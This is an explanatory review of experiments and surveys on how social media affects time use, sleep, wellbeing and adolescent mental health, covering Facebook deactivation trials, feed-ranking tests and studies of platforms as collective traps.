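The best-known deactivation experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), took place in autumn 2018. The researchers recruited American Facebook users through adverts that mentioned only a study of internet browsing, to avoid attracting people who already wanted to quit. They asked 2,743 users for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The main comparison covers 1,661 people who named less than $102. The researchers paid 580 of them, chosen at random, $102 to deactivate, and the other 1,081 were the control group.

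Allcott and colleagues checked the paid group's accounts about four times a day and found them deactivated 90% of the time. Participants could still use Messenger, Facebook's chat service. All but 24 people completed the final survey, which took place just after the midterm elections.

Deactivation freed about 60 minutes a day. Participants rated how much time they spent on other activities on a five-point scale, from "a lot less" than usual to "a lot more".

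| Outcome | Effect of deactivation |
|---|---|
| Watching television alone | +0.17σ |
| Other offline activities alone | +0.25σ |
| Time with friends and family | +0.16σ |
| Other social media | −0.27σ |
| Other online activities | −0.14σ |
| News knowledge (combined index) | −0.19σ |
| Wellbeing (combined index) | +0.09σ |

People spent more time with others and also more time alone. The survey does not show how they divided the hour, because "a lot more" television could mean twenty minutes or two hours. Among social activities, going out to dinner, getting together with friends and spending time with parents increased the most. But when participants listed the friends they had met in the past week, they named about as many as the control group did, so they may have spent longer with the same people.

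The fall in other online activities is more surprising. People who have no reason to check Facebook may pick up their phones less, and they no longer follow its links to other sites. Some may also have avoided apps such as Spotify, because logging in through Facebook would have reactivated their accounts.

Deactivation also reduced the time people spent on news by 8 minutes a day, from an average of 52, and they did not make up for it with newspapers, radio or television. In a quiz on ten recent news stories, their average score was 0.14 lower than the control group's 7.26. Facebook had therefore been encouraging people to follow the news, which would count in its favour on most objective lists. However, the people who left became somewhat less polarised in their political views.

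The gain in wellbeing was small. Life satisfaction improved most, by 0.12σ, which is about half a point on a scale with a maximum of 21. People's answers to text messages asking how they felt at that moment showed no significant difference. Allcott and colleagues also compared heavy and light users at the start of the experiment. That comparison implied an effect of 0.23σ, well over twice the overall experimental result, probably in part because unhappy people turn to Facebook.

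Experiences also varied widely around the average. One participant had gone back to reading and playing the piano, "which I used to do daily until the phone took ...". Another, a self-described introvert, had relied on Facebook for company and felt cut off without it. The participants were younger, better educated and more left-leaning than the average user, and each of them left Facebook while their friends stayed on it.

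### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested a broader restriction in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*. They recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Calls and text messages still worked, and participants could go online on a computer. One randomly chosen group started the block immediately, and the other started after two weeks of normal use.

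Only about a quarter of the participants kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. Castelo and colleagues' main analysis still included everyone who completed the surveys, which avoids comparing only the most determined people with the waiting group. Phone use fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day in the group that blocked first, and hardly changed in the waiting group until its own block began.

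Wellbeing rose from 4.65 to 5.05 on a seven-point scale in the first group, and from 4.45 to 4.54 in the waiting group. The first group therefore gained 0.31 points more, or about 0.27 standard deviations. Castelo and colleagues report the effect as 0.46 and describe the known effect of blocking Facebook as only a fifth as large. But they divide by the standard deviation of the changes in people's scores, which is smaller than that of the scores themselves. In the units Allcott and colleagues used for the Facebook result, the effect is about three times as large as theirs.

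The researchers also report that 91% of participants improved on at least one of three outcomes (wellbeing, mental health and attention). This is less impressive than it sounds because, without any block, 47% of the waiting group improved on wellbeing, 52% on mental health and 46% on attention. If the three outcomes were independent, 86% of that group would have improved on at least one, though the true figure is probably lower because wellbeing and mental health tend to change together.

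In the five-minute attention test, participants had to press a key when they saw a picture of a city and hold back when they saw a mountain. The average improvement was about as large as ten years of age-related decline, and wishful thinking is less likely to explain it than it is to explain a survey answer.

People said they spent more time than usual on offline activities (socialising in person, exercising, being in nature, reading and hobbies). Their rating for this group rose from 2.75 to 3.36 on a scale where 3 means the usual amount. Their rating for news, television, films and YouTube fell from 3.10 to 2.70, but they may not have watched less television, because the block had removed YouTube from their phones.

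Castelo and colleagues then estimated how much of the gain in wellbeing these changes accounted for. For each possible cause, they multiplied the average change during the block by how strongly that change was associated with a change in wellbeing. Changes in time use accounted for about 28% of the gain in wellbeing (17% from offline activities and 11% from reduced media use) and 24% of the gain in mental health. A greater feeling of self-control accounted for 40% of the gain in wellbeing, feeling more connected to others for 20%, and extra sleep for 5%. None of these changes explained the improvement in attention.

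The 28% is a rough estimate. It would be too high if people who feel better for some other reason go out more, which they may. It could also be too low, since some of the feeling of connection presumably came from seeing people. 83% of participants were keen to use their phones less and knew the study was about smartphones and wellbeing, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. The block also removed maps, work email and everything else on the mobile internet, so the results are not about feeds alone.

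### Moving to another app

Someone who gives up one feed for another regains very little time for the activities that feeds displace. Goodman and colleagues measured this switching by tracking people's Android phones for four weeks in June 2023. They offered randomly chosen users $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook (in a study of 3,500 people) or Instagram (in a study of 2,768). Facebook use fell by 56 minutes a day relative to the control group, and Instagram use fell by 35.

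The diversion ratio is the share of this time that moved to a particular alternative:

diversion ratio = increase in the alternative ÷ reduction in the original app.

For example, time in the web browser rose by 5.3 minutes when people cut their Facebook use, so its ratio is 5.3 ÷ 56, or about 10%.

| Where the time went | From Facebook | From Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Off the phone | 39% | 29% |
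| Games | 14% | 3% |
| Web browser | 10% | 18% |
| YouTube | 8% | 19% |
| TikTok | 5% | 10% |
| Snapchat and Meta's other feed | 6% | 16% |
| Other apps | 18% | 5% |

People therefore still spent most of that time on their phones. "Off the phone" covers the rest of the 24 hours, so it includes laptops and television as well as sleep and dinner with friends. The Instagram figure is also very imprecise, with a confidence interval from about zero to nearly 60%. The researchers had worked for Meta in an antitrust case in which the company argued that it competes with a wide range of apps and offline activities, and these results support that argument. However, they tracked actual phone use instead of relying on people's memories.

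Aridor (2025), in *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, blocked Instagram or YouTube on the phones of several hundred people, mostly students, for one or two weeks. Time on other social apps rose by 22.7% when Instagram was blocked and by 15.1% when YouTube was. But total phone time fell by 51 minutes a day in the YouTube group, about as long as participants had usually spent on YouTube. Only a little of that time moved to YouTube on a computer. A survey of offline activities was inconclusive about how they spent the rest.

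Some of this switching may do people good. According to *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), students in a trial by Collis and Eggers greatly increased their use of WhatsApp when the researchers restricted their use of Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. Half an hour of messaging friends could be worth more to them than half an hour on a feed.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 2018 experiment, in which people who left Facebook reported spending less time on other apps too. Their reports may have been wrong, as a direct count of their tweets showed no significant change. People also had fewer substitutes in 2018, because TikTok had only just become available in the United States. The tracked results from 2023 are probably the better guide to what happens when someone cuts back on one app today.

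### Sleep and study

Feeds seem likely to displace sleep because so much scrolling happens in bed. Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan (2026), in *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep*, followed nearly 7,000 Americans who started using TikTok and inferred when they slept from their phone activity. Heavy users' total screen time rose by 221 minutes a week, about half an hour a day, with the largest increase late at night. They went to bed later and slept moderately less. They also spent less time on other social media and games, so TikTok took time from other apps as well as from the rest of their lives. The study found no effects among light users.

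The researchers compared the change after people adopted an app with the change over the same period among people who had not adopted it, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effects of seasons and general trends, but app use was not randomly assigned, and someone who started staying up late after losing a job might have become a heavy TikTok user for that reason. The University of Washington's Foster School of Business reports that heavy Netflix adoption had no measurable effect on sleep in the same research, which suggests that short videos are harder to stop watching than films. However, the data came from phones, and many people watch Netflix on a television.

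Participants in the mobile internet experiment reported sleeping 7.39 hours a night after the block, about 17 minutes more than the 7.10 hours they reported before it. The block halved their phone use.

Evidence about studying is weaker. EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* describes a trial of three restrictions on teenagers: removing social media apps, limiting each app to 15 minutes, and an overnight curfew. All three groups reported studying more, concentrating better and sleeping better. However, teenagers may say they are studying more when adults hope they are. The curfew was the easiest for families to keep to and improved sleep most consistently, while removing the apps caused the most social and emotional difficulty. When Collis and Eggers limited university students to 10 minutes of social media a day, they found no significant effect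 on academic success. The students mostly moved to messaging, so the limit may not have freed much time for study.

### When a feed starts something

Feeds also introduce people to activities they would not otherwise have tried. For example, Colleen Hoover's novel *It Ends with Us* came out in 2016 and reached the top of the bestseller lists several years later, after readers praised it on BookTok, the part of TikTok where people recommend books.

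The videos very probably sold copies of that novel, but we can't tell from sales whether people read more. Suppose 100 people buy a novel after seeing it in a feed, and 60 of them read it. If 40 of those 60 would otherwise have read a different book, only 20 people have done any extra reading, though the publisher would still see 100 sales.

In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 51% of American YouTube users said the site was very important for working out how to do things they had not done before. Many of them presumably searched for the instructional videos they needed, in which case the recommender had little to do with it. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) found that people who repeatedly watched a skill such as throwing darts or moonwalking grew more confident that they could do it, but performed no better. They had watched without practising, though, and someone who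 follows a video while repairing a bicycle may well manage to fix it.

Some recommenders suggest places to go. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, point out that researchers cannot observe what a user would have experienced without the suggestion. They propose that the software should estimate an outing's net value, meaning its benefit minus the cost of getting there, and recommend it only if it passes a test. One test is whether the net value is likely to be positive. Another is whether the expected regret is small, where

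regret = net value of the best available activity − net value of the recommended one.

Suppose a restaurant across town has a benefit of 8 and a travel cost of 5, while a nearby café has a benefit of 5 and a travel cost of 1. The restaurant's net value is 3, so it passes the first test. The café's is 4, so recommending the restaurant causes a regret of 1 and may fail the second test. But the café is a fair comparison only if the user would have gone there. If they would have stayed at home with a feed worth 1, the restaurant improves their evening by 2. Uğurel and Yabe tested their proposal on simulated travellers, so it is uncertain how well software could estimate these values for real people.

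Deactivation experiments can also easily miss benefits of this kind. If a video persuaded someone to take up running last year, she will probably still be running during four weeks without the app, so the experiment will record no loss. A platform could test for these benefits directly by showing randomly chosen users more videos about running clubs or beginners' music lessons, and asking them six months later what they had taken up. Few such experiments exist, so we know much less about which activities people start because of a feed than about what they do when they leave it.

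### What a shifted hour is worth

Time-use surveys offer one way to put a value on displacement. In some years, respondents to the American Time Use Survey have rated three of their activities from the previous day, on a scale from 0 to 6, for how happy they felt and how meaningful they found each activity.

Suppose the average ratings for meaning are 2 for feeds and other phone apps, 3 for television and 5 for time with friends. Someone gives up an hour of Facebook. Following the tracked results from 2023, about 60% of the hour goes to other apps. Let the rest divide equally between television and friends. The gain in meaning is

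(0.6 × 2) + (0.2 × 3) + (0.2 × 5) − 2 = 0.8 points.

If we had assumed that the whole hour would go to friends, we would have estimated a gain of 3 points, nearly four times as much.

The average of 0.8 may hide large differences between people. Of every five people, one might spend the whole hour with friends and gain 3 points, another might watch television and gain 1, and the other three might open a different app and gain nothing. The average for time with friends may also be a poor estimate of how people would rate an extra hour of it, because they tend to arrange to see friends when they are in the mood. The rating of 2 for feeds would combine an hour of watching quarrels in car parks with an hour of watching cello lessons. Ratings also depend on the question asked, since an hour of cello practice might rate high for meaning and low for happiness.

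Ratings of a single day also leave out what an hour of video leads to later. Suppose one hour in fifty persuades someone to take up a hobby, and they spend 30 hours on it that they rate 1.5 points higher than what they would have done instead. Those 45 points average 0.9 per hour of video, slightly more than the 0.8 gained by giving up an hour. If only one hour in five thousand has this effect, the average is less than 0.01.

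## What feeds do to wellbeing

People who left Facebook for four weeks in 2018 gained about 0.09 standard deviations in wellbeing, but they gave up the whole platform, so the result does not show which part of it had been bothering them. Other researchers have therefore changed how a feed ranks posts while people kept using it, or hidden only one kind of post. A company can learn more from those studies about how to improve its feed.

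### Leaving a platform

The largest deactivation experiments took place before the 2020 US presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. Researchers from Meta worked with unpaid academics, who had the final say over the analysis and the text.

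The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because everybody deactivated for at least a week, participants had less reason to guess what result the researchers expected, and the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

Afterwards, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into an index. Some people who had agreed to stay away did not, so the researchers adjusted for this. Roughly,

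effect of staying off = difference between the groups ÷ reduction in use.

The group with the larger payment used Facebook on 87% fewer days than the control group, so the estimated effect of 0.060σ corresponds to a difference of about 0.052σ between the groups. The effect for Instagram was 0.041σ.

The Facebook estimate is unusually precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03σ to 0.09σ. The Instagram estimate is less secure. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 2% of the time, which would pass the usual test for a single outcome. But the researchers examined 61 outcomes, most of them political, and after they adjusted for this, the result no longer met the threshold they had set in advance.

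Leaving Facebook or Instagram has a small effect on emotional state. Staying off Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%. But leaving an app costs less than therapy, and far more people could do it.

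Leaving Facebook benefited people over 35 more than younger people. Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram (0.111 standard deviations), more than twice the estimate for any other group. This fits the widespread worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the differences among the Instagram groups could be chance. Heavy users did not gain significantly more than light users on either platform, which is a little surprising if time spent there causes the harm.

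Some participants let the researchers track their phones. Those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they freed up on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it there. If leaving Instagram did make people feel better, the reason can't be that they spent more time offline. They probably found the other apps less upsetting. The experiments also compared each platform with its substitutes, so an experiment that removed all social media might find a larger effect.

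Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part, so the results may not apply to users in general. The election may also have affected the results, because the control group felt worse around polling day than before or after it. However, politically active people did not gain significantly more from leaving, so there is no sign that political posts caused the effect.

Meta also ran its own deactivation experiment in 2020, with the media measurement company Nielsen. It became public in November 2025 through documents from a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other companies. *Social media is harming adolescents…* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) quotes Meta's summary, which reports that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. One employee reportedly warned that burying the results would put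 Meta in the position of the tobacco companies. Meta called off further work and, according to the same documents, said that the "existing media narrative" about the company had "tainted" the findings.

This objection is partly reasonable because participants' expectations could affect their answers, as in the mobile internet experiment. But it is a better reason to improve the experiment than to abandon it. The election study used a design that should have reduced the problem, and it still found an improvement. Haidt and Rausch give neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects, and the lawyers suing Meta had a reason to quote the most damaging passages. We therefore learn more from the internal study about Meta's conduct than about how much Facebook affects people.

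### Changing the ranking

Instagram showed the newest posts first until 2016, when it switched to an algorithmic feed. *The Dark Side of Social Media* (Mandile, 2025) uses this switch to study how ranking affects mental health, with data from a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. It compares people with Instagram accounts to users of other platforms, using difference-in-differences, the same method as the TikTok sleep study.

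Mandile found that the algorithmic feed worsened teenagers' mental health, apparently by showing them more posts that made them compare themselves unfavourably with others. The result did not seem to come from teenagers becoming more willing to report problems.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if Instagram had kept its old feed. That assumption could fail if teenagers who liked Instagram were already becoming more anxious. It could also fail if something else about Instagram changed, and in August 2016 the company introduced Stories, posts that disappear after a day. A before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effects of two changes made within months of each other. Mandile's result is a reason to suspect engagement-based ranking, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would be.

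Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report such an experiment, though it tested different rankings. They installed a browser extension on the computers of 9,386 American adults and randomly assigned each person to the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. The extension changed feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election.

One alternative moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned. Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and a fourth replaced them with ones that a language model predicted both sides would value. The fifth added news that matched the user's interests, drawn from 95 credible sources.

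Taken together, the five rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. They increased active use on X and decreased it on Facebook and Reddit, by less than half a minute a day on each platform. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, but Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing.

The experiment would probably have detected a large average effect on wellbeing, since it could detect a change of 0.03 standard deviations in political feelings. But mood varies more from week to week than feelings about a political party, so a small effect could have gone undetected. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The extension also worked only on computers, so people who scrolled on their phones still saw the usual feed there.

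The result is compatible with Mandile's. Four of the five rankings aimed to reduce political hostility and the fifth aimed to inform people about the news, so none directly addressed the social comparison that Mandile thinks harmed teenagers. A ranking that showed 15-year-olds fewer photographs of classmates looking flawless might have a different effect, but the experiment didn't test one and had no 15-year-old participants.

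### Hiding toxic posts

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that people felt worse when they saw less toxic content, meaning posts and comments rude or disrespectful enough that they might make someone leave a discussion. They followed 664 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. For some of them, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments for six weeks, and the remaining posts moved up to fill the gap. A classifier estimated what fraction of human judges would call each item toxic, and the extension hid anything that scored above 0.33.

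The researchers measured symptoms with standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. Hiding toxic posts raised a combined index of symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations. Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale and depression by 1 point on a 27-point scale. The share of people who reached the "moderate" level on either questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points, although reaching that level is not a diagnosis. Symptoms were still higher six weeks after the main part of the study ended.

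Gaps in people's conversations are unlikely to explain the effect, because the researchers hid a similar share of posts at random for another group, whose symptoms did not change. Expectations are also an unlikely explanation. People in a deactivation experiment know that they have left Facebook, but users who had toxic posts hidden from them were no more likely than others to say that their social media experience had changed.

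The researchers' explanation is that hostile posts are often part of a social life. If a user's cousin gets into a furious argument about a new cycle lane, the argument is unpleasant to read, but it tells the user what people she knows care about, and her feed may seem emptier without it. Loneliness rose by 0.34σ when the extension hid toxic posts. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary people and fewer from celebrities and organisations. It was 0.17σ among people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21σ among those who mainly used X, but only 0.01σ among those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friendships.

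Politics seems to have played a part too. Symptoms rose by 0.19σ among Democrats and 0.16σ among Republicans, but by only 0.03σ among independents. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side, so users were seeing less from their allies. Users also came to think slightly less well of themselves compared with others, perhaps because they saw fewer people behaving badly.

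The true effect may well be smaller than 0.15σ. The estimate's standard error is 0.05σ, so the confidence interval runs from about 0.05σ to 0.25σ. With a standard error this large, an estimate is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.10σ. If the true effect were 0.05σ, every significant estimate of harm would therefore be at least about double the true effect. The comparisons between platforms and parties are even less certain, because they divide the 664 people into smaller groups.

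The result is also hard to reconcile with the deactivation experiments. If leaving Facebook improves emotional state by 0.06σ, and the toxic posts on it were doing 0.15σ of good, then everything else on Facebook must do about 0.21σ of harm. That is possible, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that social comparison could explain it. But the two studies used different questions and different people, so this calculation is only a rough check. One of the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge moved toxic posts down, and the combined results for all five showed no effect on wellbeing. However, people could still find those posts by scrolling, and the combined result could hide harm from a single ranking.

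Even if the effect is real, a platform might have good reasons to remove abuse. Hateful posts can harm the people they are about, and the researchers cite evidence that reducing such posts leads to fewer hate crimes. They suggest labelling toxic posts so that users can decide whether to read them, and treating posts from ordinary people more leniently than those from influencers and institutions.

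### Heavy and light users in different countries

These experiments tested adults, mostly for a few weeks. Much of the evidence about teenagers, and about countries outside North America, comes from surveys that compare heavy users with light users. The 2020 experiments give another reason to distrust such comparisons. When Allcott and colleagues analysed their data as if there had been no random assignment, the estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

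The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* draws on PISA, an international survey of school students. *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use* (Twenge, Diomino and Rio, 2026) analysed PISA responses from more than 270,000 students aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries. The table shows how much lower life satisfaction was, on a scale from 0 to 10, among students who used social media for more than seven hours a day than among those who used it for less than one hour.

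| | Western Europe | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | Almost 1 point | A little over half a point |
| Boys | Almost half a point | About zero |

Individual scores vary widely around these averages. Twenge and colleagues found that the heaviest users and students who never used social media were both more likely than light users to rate their lives at 4 or below, but also more likely to give a perfect 10. Some students who spend seven hours a day on social media may have busy social lives, while others may be lonely.

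What people do online also matters. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues' *International evidence on happiness and social media* (2026) found that students who spent time on communication, news, learning or making things to post were more satisfied with their lives, while those who spent it on social media, games or browsing for fun were less satisfied. Very high use of any of the seven activities in the survey was associated with lower satisfaction.

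In Latin America, people who used platforms designed mainly for keeping in touch were happier, while heavy users of platforms with algorithmic feeds tended to be less happy. Similarly, in the Middle East and North Africa, the most troubling platforms were those where people mainly watch and much of what they see is influencers' pictures and videos. This pattern fits Mandile's suggestion about social comparison. It also fits the simpler explanation that people with more friends send more messages.

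Regional differences make it harder to blame social media for the whole decline in young people's happiness. According to Helliwell and colleagues, people under 25 are happier than they were about twenty years ago in 85 of 136 countries. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, their average rating of their lives has fallen by 0.86 points out of 10. Yet young people use social media heavily almost everywhere, including in Latin America, where their wellbeing is high.

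The report's editors conclude that heavy social media use is "an important part of the explanation" for the decline in some countries. That seems stronger than their own survey evidence supports. Helliwell and colleagues found a closer link between use and low satisfaction in Western Europe and English-speaking countries than elsewhere, but the difference was too small to explain the large falls there. A sense of belonging at school also mattered much more than social media use. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between those with a strong and a weak sense of belonging was four times the gap between light and heavy social media users.

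### The dispute over adolescents

Haidt and Rausch think we already know enough to act. They make two separate claims, that social media is not reasonably safe for adolescents now and that it was a substantial cause of the rise in mental illness in the 2010s. They are more confident in the first claim, because an experiment run today can't establish what happened in 2012.

Their case combines seven kinds of evidence. Three are testimony from young people, from the adults around them, and from inside the companies. For example, an internal Instagram survey found that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. The other four are surveys taken at one time, studies that follow people over time, experiments in which people cut down their use, and natural experiments. In most of the natural experiments they cite, mental health worsened where fast internet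 arrived, especially among girls and young women.

Haidt and Rausch disagree with their critics partly about the size of the effects. They rely on an analysis by Burnell and colleagues of 32 experiments, in which cutting down on social media reduced depression by 0.19σ and anxiety by 0.28σ and raised wellbeing by 0.22σ. These effects are at least three times the Facebook effect in the 2020 experiments. The 32 experiments had only 5,544 participants in total, about 173 each, and small experiments are more likely to be published if they find an effect. On the other hand, many of the 32 restricted social media more broadly than the 2020 experiments, in which people could move to another app.

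Whether cutting down raises wellbeing by 0.22σ or 0.06σ makes a large difference to how many people score in the range that suggests clinical depression. Haidt and Rausch calculate the effect of a 0.22σ gain for everyone, using a scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people start below 41. A gain of 0.22σ would reduce that to 5.0%, a fall of roughly a third, while a gain of 0.06σ would reduce it to 6.8%, a fall of about a tenth. Both figures assume that people near the cutoff gain as much as everyone else.

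Researchers also disagree about which results to combine. A review of 226 studies by Hancock and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and overall wellbeing, but correlations of 0.18 with anxiety and 0.13 with depression. Haidt and Rausch argue that combining the outcomes obscured these links. They make a similar point about Christopher Ferguson's analysis of experiments, which found no clear benefit from cutting down on social media. When other researchers separated the experiments by length, they found that cutting down for less than a week made people feel worse, while cutting down for longer made them feel better. The criticism is fair, although dividing results into enough groups will usually turn up some that look bad.

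Better data could settle much of this. A large trial in which teenagers gave up all social media for several months would help show how big the effects are. More studies that follow teenagers over time could show whether heavy use comes before depression or after it. Haidt and Rausch cite several in which use came first, but also acknowledge a recent one by Cheng and colleagues in which use did not predict later symptoms.

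In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared the evidence cited in reports on adolescents and social media from the American Psychological Association, the National Academies of Sciences and the US Surgeon General. Together, the reports cited 617 different journal articles, only four of which appeared in all three. Of the 355 articles mainly about the effects of social media, just 17% used methods that could plausibly establish causes. About the same share were experiments, so the count may understate the contribution of reviews, some of which pool experimental results.

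They also found mistakes in official reports. One report claimed that endless scrolling is particularly risky for young people, but the study it cited was about self-control among Mexican-American teenagers and did not examine social media. Official reports can therefore be unreliable, though such errors are not evidence that scrolling is safe.

The National Academies and the Surgeon General's office reviewed similar kinds of research but reached different conclusions. The National Academies said the evidence did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The Surgeon General's office said there was too little evidence to conclude that social media was safe enough, and recommended limiting children's access. Both statements can be true because they apply different burdens of proof. Additional studies cannot decide whether harm or safety should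 have to be proven.

A jury recently found Meta and Google liable for harming young users' mental health, according to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026). Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply the standard of an American civil trial, in which the jury decides what is more likely than not. They say this standard suits cases where neither kind of mistake is much worse than the other. But they argue that wrongly restricting social media would do little harm, because teenagers would only have to wait until 16, while wrongly calling it safe would be catastrophic. If so, the standard of proof should be lower than in a civil trial.

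Suppose that p is the probability that social media causes serious harm, H is the cost of failing to prevent that harm, and C is the cost of an unnecessary restriction. If the restriction would work, it is worth having when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + H).

If failing to prevent the harm and imposing an unnecessary restriction would be equally bad, the probability threshold for an age limit is 50%. It falls to 20% if failing to prevent the harm would be four times as bad, and rises to 67% if an unnecessary restriction would be twice as bad. Two people who agree that the probability is 40% can therefore reasonably disagree about an age limit. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski accept that governments often have to act without certainty, but they note warnings that strict age limits could hurt young people who benefit from online contact and might not address the causes of harm.

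People also mean different things by "safe". In a Pew survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 74% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, while 25% of girls and 14% of boys said it harmed their mental health. Haidt and Rausch consider a product unsafe if it harms a substantial share of its users, however many others benefit, as with alcohol. A deactivation experiment instead measures the average effect, in which one person's benefit can cancel another's harm. Even if that average were near zero, unwanted sexual advances to 13-year-olds would still be unacceptable, and reducing them may require different measures from reducing everyone's screen time.

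Australia raised the minimum age for ten social media platforms from 13 to 16 in December 2025. Comparing teenagers just above and just below the new limit could provide some of the missing evidence about this age group. It would also test what happens when a whole class loses an app together, which experiments on individuals cannot show.

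## Why people use platforms they wish did not exist

A teenager who gives up an app while her classmates keep it may miss their jokes and plans. She would lose much less if they all gave it up, so she can have good reason to keep using an app she wishes did not exist. A product is a collective trap if each person uses it because others do, even though many would prefer that nobody had it.

Suppose each student in a year group gets 0 if nobody uses an app, −2 if everyone uses it, and −5 if everyone else uses it but she doesn't. They all use the app because −2 is better than −5. A student would need a payment of 3 to quit alone, but she would pay up to 2 to get rid of the app for everyone. A researcher who asked 1,000 such students how much they would need to be paid to quit alone would conclude that the app benefits them by 3,000 in total, when it leaves them 2,000 worse off than if it did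 not exist.

These students are not acting on impulse, so people can be in a trap without having self-control problems. Their behaviour shows only that they prefer using the app to being left out. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, compares this to a party that someone attends but would be glad to see cancelled. If she stayed at home, the host might think she disliked him, or her friends might grow closer without her.

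### What students would give up to be rid of TikTok

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for traps of this kind among American college students in the summer of 2023. They first asked 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using the platform. Software raised or lowered the offer after each answer until it had narrowed the amount to a $20 range. The researchers said they would pick one student at each university and have a computer generate the actual offer. A student whose minimum was below that offer would receive the full offer, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

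The researchers then repeated the question, but told students to assume that every other participant at their university had also received an offer to quit. Finally, they asked each student to choose whether all the participants, including that student, would leave the platform or stay. Students who wanted everyone to leave then said whether they would turn down a sum of money offered for letting everyone stay.

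| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if others also had an offer to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would give up for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who preferred everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

Sunstein reports that users would need to be paid $59 to leave TikTok if others stayed, but would pay $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. These figures come from the 2023 draft by Bursztyn and colleagues, who later revised them.

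We can use the same results to work out how much students mind being left out:

payment needed to quit alone = value of the platform existing − value of being left out.

In the invented example, 3 = −2 − (−5). For the average TikTok user, 55 = −24 − (−79), so a month off TikTok while others used it would be $79 worse than a month in which none of the participants used it. For Instagram, the difference is $53. Students who did not use the platforms also disliked being left out. On average, they would have given up $65 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram, although the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people.

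In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked users of map apps the same questions, and on average these users wanted to keep the apps. This suggests that the students were not just expressing a dislike of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones. The researchers also asked users who wished their platform did not exist why they stayed. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok.

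The evidence for a trap is weaker for Instagram than for TikTok. The median Instagram user would have had to be paid about $10 to accept a shared break, so the average is negative only because some students would have paid large sums for one. But when the researchers asked more simply whether students would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes and only 33% of TikTok users did. Someone might well enjoy a month's break from TikTok with friends without wanting it to disappear for good, but the reversal is a reason not to rely heavily on any one of these percentages.

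The shared break also never took place. The researchers had promised to run it at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students, but they didn't reach that share anywhere. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of the break happening at 45% on average. That was optimistic, since the survey company's panel included only about 7% of undergraduates at these universities. Students who thought the break more likely gave answers at least as negative as the others did, so doubt about the break probably doesn't explain the results.

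Only 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Of those, 57% preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, which is still a large share of users. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that organises group breaks from social media, so they now have a commercial interest in the idea.

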